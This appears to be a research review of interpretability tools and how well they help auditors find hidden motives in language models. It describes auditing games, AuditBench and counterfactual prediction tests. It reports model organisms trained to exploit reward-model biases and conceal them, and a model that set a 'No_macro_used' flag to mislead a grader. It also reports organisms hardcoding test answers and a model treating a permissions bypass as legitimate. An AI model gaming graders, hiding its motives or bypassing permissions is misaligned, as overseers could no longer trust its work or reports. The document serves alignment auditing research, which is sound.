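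For the calculator, "Claude trusted its own arithmetic" and "Claude meant to deceive" are both easy guesses to come up with, and the attribution graph was useful because it helped decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right cause of an unexpected behaviour. If so, the harder task is identifying the right one. In their main experiment, NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles did not help with a version of that task, but the experiment did not include attribution graphs.

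The best defence of NLAs is that explaining a known behaviour is only one of their uses. The guessing test begins after someone has noticed something strange and described it. An investigator with many transcripts may not know which ones to look at, and some problems leave nothing visibly odd to describe. In one test, for example, Bazzani and Mossing examine whether an NLA can catch a model silently making something up. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test doesn't cover two real uses: scanning many transcripts for unusual explanations, and forming hypotheses about a model deliberately trained to behave oddly.

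Researchers can also scan transcripts using SAE features instead of written explanations. During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and monitored them on a fraction of the training transcripts. A Claude-based system then filtered the transcripts they flagged. This method works only for concepts chosen in advance, whereas an NLA explanation can mention others.

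Even a striking NLA explanation may tell a careful reader little that is new. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was asked to write a script without using macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of the script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Someone who read the script would probably suspect this from the variable's name. The explanation is more useful if it leads an investigator to a script that nobody would otherwise have read.

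## Tests on models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can rarely be sure they have found the real cause of a model's behaviour. In an auditing game, one team plants the cause by training a model to have a hidden problem, and investigators who don't know what the problem is try to find it. The team that trained the model knows the answer, so it can count how often investigators succeed with and without a given tool. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism.

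### The reward-bias game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its target model tries to get high scores from reward models, which automatically score a chatbot's responses in place of human raters during much of its training. A chatbot can learn to exploit consistent errors in these scores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained in two stages. The text for the first stage included invented documents about an invented academic paper attributed to a research group at Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were not, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering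 users and to hide that it was doing so.

To win, the investigator has to discover that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them, which explains all the odd behaviours. Noticing the chocolate is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found this explanation.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on a new one.

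### What the sparse autoencoder learned from

Interpretability tools and a search tool for training data were both key to the agents' wins in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out.

The successful SAE may therefore have worked mostly as an indirect way to search the training data, since the excerpts used to interpret its features could include the planted documents. Without those documents, the idea of a known reward-model bias is rare enough to fall into one of the SAE's coverage gaps. This seriously limits the method in real audits, where the text behind a hidden motive might be extremely rare, or might not exist at all if the model pieced the motive together from many documents.

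### The NLA comparison

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and an SAE on generic text that included none of the invented documents. Both tools used activations from the same layer, just before the model's midpoint. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the target's training data, or some combination of these.

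Each run ended with a report that named a root cause and as many individual quirks as the agent had found. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric the team tuned on 22 hand-graded examples and then froze. A report could win by naming the Oxford study, by finding the documents, or by citing internal evidence in which the model labelled its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. The team added explicit credit for internal evidence because the 2025 grader had undervalued it. That seems fair, but it means a sentence written by the verbalizer can be enough to win.

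| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Win rate rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Both stages | Win rate rose | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the method. In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the explanations, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected chocolate to the other quirks.

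The NLA didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage text, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately without it. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from the second stage and mostly searched there.

The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already noticed to the motive behind it.

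The result depended heavily on the choice of layer. The team picked this one because Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth the team used for its main tests on other Claude models, often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer, and could easily have trained an NLA on the wrong one. Even at the earlier layer, mentions of reward-model bias on nine test prompts generally increased as the NLA trained but also spiked about halfway through, and the team could not explain why.

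The winning explanations might have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this latent knowledge. The advantage is legitimate, because a developer auditing its own model could also start from a copy. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to show whether the explanations depend on the target's activations.

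### What a 15% win rate is worth

At a win rate of 15%, an investigator who runs the agent once will miss the motive about 85% of the time. Ten independent runs would include at least one win about 80% of the time, or 72% if the true rate is 12%. Without an NLA, ten runs would include at least one win at most 26% of the time.

In a real audit, it would be hard to know which of the ten reports to believe. Most would be wrong, and there would be no grader with the answer, as there is in the game, to identify the correct one. The increase from 13% to 42% in the 2025 game suggests that pooling can preserve some of the benefit, although those agents used a different model and different tools.

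A tool like this is therefore useful as a source of leads. Once an explanation mentions reward models, the investigator can look for the idea in the training data or design prompts to test it. A report is much less useful when the agent has found nothing. If an investigator initially puts the chance of a hidden motive at 50%, and the agent never raises a false alarm, one clean report should lower that probability only to 46%. The win rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

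### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

All these figures come from one model organism with an unusual motive. AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 model organisms, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from synthetic documents that described it. They then trained all four not to confess, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The scoring was generous, because the agent submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. It also had to identify only the behaviour, not the motive behind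 it.

The activation tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predictions of the next word. They did not include NLAs. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts and returned the target's responses in bulk, without using activations.

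| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many responses with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages written by the target in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Activation tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, each beating plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

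The gains could be large in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE's features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the agent also found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two of the bulk prompting tools.

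These results conflict with the NLA comparison less than they appear to, because NLAs didn't help agents find more individual behaviours either. Enough varied prompting will often expose a behaviour, since it has to show up in some response. Activation tools have more chance to help with finding a motive, which may never appear in a response.

### Good evidence in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. In one test, they gave a tool's output to a model and asked it for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

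Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue raw text, it never did. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Even with the right evidence, the agent sometimes didn't form the right hypothesis. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

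The design of the tools may explain part of the gap. The SAE and oracle tools returned fixed readings from 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't ask the oracle its own questions. In the NLA comparison, the agent could provoke a quirk and then read the activations from that response. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also use the same readings better. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these tools as set up for this agent, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do with them.

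### Planted concepts that show up everywhere

Many model organisms may also be unrealistically easy to read. Researchers usually make them by narrow fine-tuning, or further training on a dataset about a single thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training can be detected in a model's activations. They ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text and took the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences, converted the averages into words with Patchscopes, and used the same averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

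The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this second model and asked it for a joke, it produced investment advice.

An agent with these readings and up to five queries identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. Details were harder to identify, and agents' answers received high grades for only 30% of the organisms when they had the readings and 1% when they did not.

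The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues checked this in three models by undoing the shift along the direction they had found. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two.

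This makes any tool that reads activations look better than it is, because the planted concept stands out against the prompt. If an explanation of a request for an omelette recipe mentions an Oxford study of reward models, even a careless reader will notice. A motive that arose naturally, such as a general wish to please the user, would fit most conversations, so it would be much easier to overlook. The problem is less severe for the reward-bias organism than for some others, since its invented documents were part of a larger body of text. But its motive is still easy to recognise because it is tied to a distinctive invented paper.

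Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after broad chat training. In models with false beliefs, adding even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made the traces much weaker, though in one model it also weakened the beliefs.

### Describing the difference between two models

An NLA can describe such differences too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token of the same prompt, then gives the result to the original model's verbalizer.

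A verbalizer trains only on whole activations, so it might have produced nonsense when given the difference between two. The researchers first checked this with word arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the explanations included the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then tested the NLA on 80 models trained to hint at a secret word without using it, built from four open models and 20 words. For most of these models, at least one explanation included the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the NLA could reveal the word before the model received a question. The results for "book" and "song" were partly false positives, because the verbalizer also produced those words when describing models with other secrets.

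Searching explanations for a known word is much easier than an audit, where the investigator has to work out which word matters. The same researchers ran a blind comparison on three models trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. An agent had to describe the fine-tuning and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.55 with the steering and Patchscopes readings that Minder and colleagues had devised, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with an NLA, and 1.80 with five ordinary queries and no activation tool.

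The NLA's writing style was part of the problem. Its explanations usually opened by naming the text's genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding, which is another case of the tool-to-agent gap. The warm start had taught the verbalizer to describe text this way.

Extra training on differences helped, at least with secret words. Rewarding the NLA for naming the secret word raised the share of explanations that named new secret words from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

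All these methods need a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. An outside investigator may not have one, and even a developer may have no earlier version that differs only in the behaviour of interest.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

If narrow fine-tuning makes tools look good, the same tools should do worse on model organisms made by other methods. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often.

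Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained further models to imitate the outputs of the first ones, again matching how often the quirk appeared. The oracles' accuracy fell to 16.3% on these imitators. Their accuracy was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. SAEs gave too little valid signal to include in the main results.

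Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to read, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. No ranking of the training methods held across quirks and models. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But the results show that a tool's score can fall by more than half while the behaviour it is supposed to detect stays the same.

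Careless training can also make a model organism harder to interpret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They also built 163 medical models with a planted bias about the patient's race, gender or age. SAE features, steering and a relative of the logit lens all helped an agent find the racial bias, but steering made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. These are correlations in small models, so they don't show that damage to a model's abilities causes the difference. They are still a reason not to discount every published win rate on the assumption that model organisms are too easy.

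### Where attribution graphs stand

The agents in the NLA comparison and AuditBench did not have attribution graphs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* did not test them, so none of these studies reports a win rate for graphs. Graphs are poorly suited to such tests because an investigator has to find the model behaving oddly before there is an output to trace. The work by Lindsey and colleagues that guided the choice of layer for the NLA studied an objective that was already known, so it did not score a search for an unknown one.

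A fairer test would give every investigator the recipe with chocolate and ask why the model included the chocolate. Attribution graphs might do well on that test, because Lindsey and colleagues often found reward-model features at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and a graph could show whether those features contributed to the word "chocolate".

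## Tests of predicting how a model's behaviour will change

Researchers can't check an explanation of an ordinary mistake against a known cause, as they can in an auditing game, where someone planted the cause. But they can edit the prompt and see whether the mistake goes away. An explanation that gives the real cause should help someone predict the result before running the model on the edited prompt. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability.

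*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes this kind of test for the explanations models give of their own answers. An observer sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts what the model will do on new inputs. A good explanation applies to many new inputs and leads to correct predictions about them. The observer can be a person or another model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. An explanation's uplift is how much more accurately observers predict the model's behaviour with it than without it.

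This kind of test can detect the improvement in prediction that an informative explanation brings. Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. A predictor saw how a model had answered one question and guessed how it would answer the other. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential single word made almost no difference, and a fluent rewrite of the evidence added only about 2 points. The model's own step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points, but much of that gain came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers.

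### Renaming two parameters

Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters are named max and min. The function computes

floor(*r* × max) + min

where *r* is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" means rounding down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, although it usually traced the individual steps correctly.

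The parameter names may have misled the model, since a function with a "max" of 10 sounds as if it shouldn't return 11. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent rename the parameters to a and b and change nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The agent also tried other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
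| None | 87% |
| Rename both, to a and b | 3% |
| Rename both, to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

A correct explanation can be too vague to predict much. Someone who knew only that the names misled Gemma would probably predict the effect of a and b, but might get other rows wrong, for instance by expecting the comment to fix the problem or the word "max" to cause it on its own.

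### From real conversations to 1,294 claims

The randomNum case comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026. About 91% of its prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest include system prompts or tool use.

For the test of interpretability tools, Gemma answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, Claude wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could use to check whether a single response showed that behaviour. An agent then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. A judging model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's conclusion, and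 the researchers kept only the high-scoring investigations.

They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The gap is sensible because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

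The false claims are plausible, since the agent thought each of those edits worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues don't use the agent's written explanations in the scoring, because they expect many of them to be partly wrong. For Gemma, the investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers cut these to 1,294 by balancing true and false claims and removing any that had a vague mechanism, that a second agent could not reproduce, or whose edit changed several things at once.

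### What the predictor saw

The predictor was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and one claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- With the SAE, it chose up to 32 token positions per call and got the labels of the 15 most active features at each. Five full calls return 2,400 labels.
- With the NLA, it chose up to 32 positions per call and got a written explanation of the activation at each.
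- With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC (the same measure as AUC), which is how often the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The researchers repeated the test with two predictors from other companies, partly because Claude models had also produced the data.

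| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and positions for Opus. The resulting changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

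The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. Giving the predictor the NLA explanation of every token in short transcripts didn't help, so a poor choice of token positions can't fully explain the failure. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

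### Causes that the explanations leave out

A true claim links some part of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both, but the predictor could usually already see both in the transcript. To measure how often the NLA explanations included this link, Karvonen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 check them for 479 true claims. For three claims (0.6%), it found an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. When it read the explanations for every token, rather than only the tokens the predictor had chosen, the figure was 1.2%.

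This isn't surprising, because an NLA's reconstruction reward doesn't require its explanations to include what caused what. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when it gives a state the role that state actually plays in producing the output. Nearly all of these explanations left out the role the predictor needed to know.

Weaker clues were more common. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But the frequency of these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Combining the two added just 0.001.

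Each tool changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on between 8% and 16% of claims, usually to "no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In two examples from earlier runs, the predictor inferred that an edit would make no difference because the NLA explanations contained nothing relevant to it. This was correct in the first example and wrong in the second. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The explanations contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly concluded that the added requirement wouldn't change the recommendation. In the second, Gemma had to introduce a story about a television star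 who "gave the crew" more than expected, and it invented a tale of secret charity. Changing "crew" to "fans" stopped this. The explanation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter.

Explanations can also point to the wrong cause. In one transcript, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor moved away from the right answer.

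### Whether a misleading hint mattered

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on a narrower version of the same question. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Qwen sometimes chose the wrong option because of the square, and sometimes it would have chosen that option without it.

The researchers separated these cases by asking the last question again without the misleading mark. They counted Qwen as influenced if it then answered correctly, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Opus 4.8 then read the NLA explanation of the activation at the final square, along with 48 labelled examples from other cases, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen.

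Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar-looking test, but they asked whether the marks in the text were on correct answers, which a verbalizer can answer by describing the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked what Qwen would have done with a different prompt.

The judge's scores stopped improving early in NLA training. They also did not improve when the researchers gave the NLA more information, in the form of activations from more layers and earlier positions, or rewarded it for true claims, although these changes improved most of the other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals. If so, even the simple NLA may already report all the information they contain about them.

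### Is the cause in the activations at all?

Karvonen and colleagues consider the same possibility. If activations don't contain enough information to support causal claims, researchers would need access to the weights or circuits. But the activations may contain the link between cause and behaviour even though current tools don't report it, or the tools may need better prompting. The overnight search and the other failed attempts make better prompting the least likely explanation.

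A good argument for circuits is that attribution graphs take the model's weights into account. A tool that reads activations can show that "Texas" is active, but how strongly "Texas" promotes "Austin" also depends on the weights, so two models could have the same "Texas" activation and use it differently.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide some evidence that knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behaviour. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly on tasks such as symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a known causal role in the answer predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. However, predicting whether an answer will be right is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

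Other evidence suggests that the activations contain more information than the tools show. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues told two models that the writer of an ethical dilemma was in the wrong. This lowered one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the other's from 72.3% to 62.5%, though the models seldom acknowledged the suggestion. The researchers trained a small network to edit mid-layer activations so that a model behaved as if the suggestion were present or absent. The network's edits, and later tests on the original models, showed that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the question itself and filler tokens such as spaces and punctuation.

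For one of the models, the trained edits recovered 47.8% of the difference in next-word probabilities. A version trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations as closely as possible recovered only 20.4%. SAEs and NLAs also learn by reconstructing activations, so they may similarly lose information that affects behaviour. However, Im and colleagues found the influence by intervening, so it is unclear whether anyone could have read it from the activations alone.

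A linear probe succeeded where the NLA explanations failed in the hint experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. This result is a more direct reason to doubt that the information is missing. But the experiment's models and hints differed from Bazzani and Mossing's, so it doesn't establish whether the information was missing in their test.

However, one study of a model's predictions about itself found no sign that access to its own internal state helped. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on claims about its own behaviour until it predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. If Qwen could draw on its internal state, it should have predicted better than a different model trained on the same claims about Qwen, but a Llama model did just as well. Earlier work had found such an advantage for the same pair of models in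 a narrow test with hints, so perhaps it takes more training to appear across varied behaviours.

Some of the behaviours may also involve little processing for a tool to describe. In one case, Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 television shows in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses. A commenter on the forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested that choices like this could be simple correlations from training, since lists of shows often begin with the best one.

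### How far the null result reaches

Anyone who can run the model could answer every question in this test by making the edit. The researchers therefore barred steering and other interventions, which would come close to running the experiment. The result is evidence about what a predictor can learn by reading activations. The test did not measure how well the tools work when researchers follow up their readings with interventions.

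It is also unclear how much better any tool could have done. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so there may be little room to improve on 0.814. Hong and Roth's test was more lenient in this respect, because the method that picked out influential sentences altered the passage and measured the effect on the answer.

Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, called it a fair test and lowered his opinion of the tools, but he had never expected them to be most useful for this kind of prediction. He is more hopeful about using them where changing the prompt is impractical. For example, researchers might want to know whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it suspected a test, but it is very hard to write a realistic scenario in which the model could kill someone. The causes of the behaviours in CHIVE were also already in the prompt for the predictor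 to read, which is not the case for many planted behaviours.

The result still matters for published audits. In announcing their work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent system card's statement that a model viewed bypassing permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual prediction. They recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive evidence. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript, so it is hard to tell what the tool added.

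### An experiment with attribution graphs

CHIVE didn't test attribution graphs, the one tool of the three that is meant to show causes. Testing them on the same claims looks feasible. The public library *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for both target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing a graph for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters takes a minute or two. Labelling the graphs by hand would be slow, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes an automatic method that found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals and then annotated 1,000 other graphs.

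For each claim, researchers would build an attribution graph by tracing back from the token where the behaviour appears, such as the "9" in Gemma's "2 to 9". The predictor would get the transcript with the labelled graph, the transcript with the same labels but scrambled edges, or the transcript alone. If predictions improved only with the real edges, the improvement would have to come from the causal links. Building the graph wouldn't break the ban on interventions, since it uses only the original prompt and the model's weights.

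A failure would be harder to interpret. Many behaviours, such as the tone of a story, have no single token to trace. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public set of SAEs and transcoders, has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so graphs for the 27B model would need per-layer transcoders. In Anthropic's comparison, these left more of the path unexplained than cross-layer ones did. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they could miss a cause that works by changing attention.

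Bazzani and Mossing's 876 cases would allow a cleaner test, because each ends in a single letter and the only question is whether the square influenced that letter. The attribution graphs would have to be built with the later method, which also explains attention scores. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) already uses attribution graphs for a related purpose, checking whether selected steps of a model's written reasoning match its internal computation.

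Researchers could run a linear probe on the same cases. If the probe separated influenced answers from the others, the information would be in the activations, and better tools for reading them might be enough. If the graphs succeeded where the probe failed, that would be good evidence that researchers need access to the circuit to make causal claims.

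## What each tool costs and who can use it

Computing an attribution graph for a model with 14 billion parameters takes a minute or two, but it requires the model's weights. Most people who use language models have no access to weights or activations, and few of those who do could afford to train every tool. The table compares the three tools on four requirements. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, and the H100 is a data-centre processor made by Nvidia.

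| Demand | SAE features | Attribution graph | NLA explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations from one layer | Weights, and activations from every layer | Activations from one layer, and a copy of the model to train |
| Training | About 3 H100-hours (one layer, 2 billion parameters) | 136 H100-hours (all layers, 1 billion parameters) | 576 H100-hours (one layer, 27 billion parameters) |
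| One reading | One matrix multiplication | A minute or two of computing | About 500 generated tokens |
| Skill | Judging whether a label fits | Grouping features and testing the result | Judging which statements to believe |

### Why a chat window is not enough

When someone uses a closed model such as Claude through a chat interface or an ordinary API (the channel through which software sends prompts and receives replies), the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back text. Some APIs also return probabilities for the next token, which the model computes after its last layer, but users don't receive the activations or the weights. SAEs and verbalizers both need activations as input, and computing the edges of a graph requires the weights.

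Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. If they run an open model on the same transcript, the readings describe the open model. Asking the closed model what is in its activations only produces more text. Outsiders can still send the closed model many varied prompts and compare the replies, and in AuditBench this exposed more hidden behaviours than the activation tools did.

A company could let outsiders read a model's features without releasing its weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered something similar for an open model, with an API that let anyone query the features (*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*). By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both the API and a demo of the features, so researchers who rely on a hosted tool may lose it partway through a project.

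### What training costs

SAEs usually take the least compute to train. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each took about 3 hours on one H100 with 300 million tokens of text, or about 12 hours with 1.5 billion. Larger SAEs can take far more compute. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on the older A100 for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, and 352 for one layer of a maths model of similar size. Those SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, compared with about 14 times for Chanin's, and were trained on 80 gigabytes of text, far more than Chanin used.

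Training a transcoder for a single layer takes about as much compute as training a small SAE. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about 3 hours on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Cross-layer transcoders take much more compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library for training them, which they used on Llama-3.2-1B. Their transcoder had 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. That is 136 GPU-hours, about 45 times as many as Chanin's SAE took on the same number of tokens, even though Llama-3.2-1B is about half the size of the model Chanin used.

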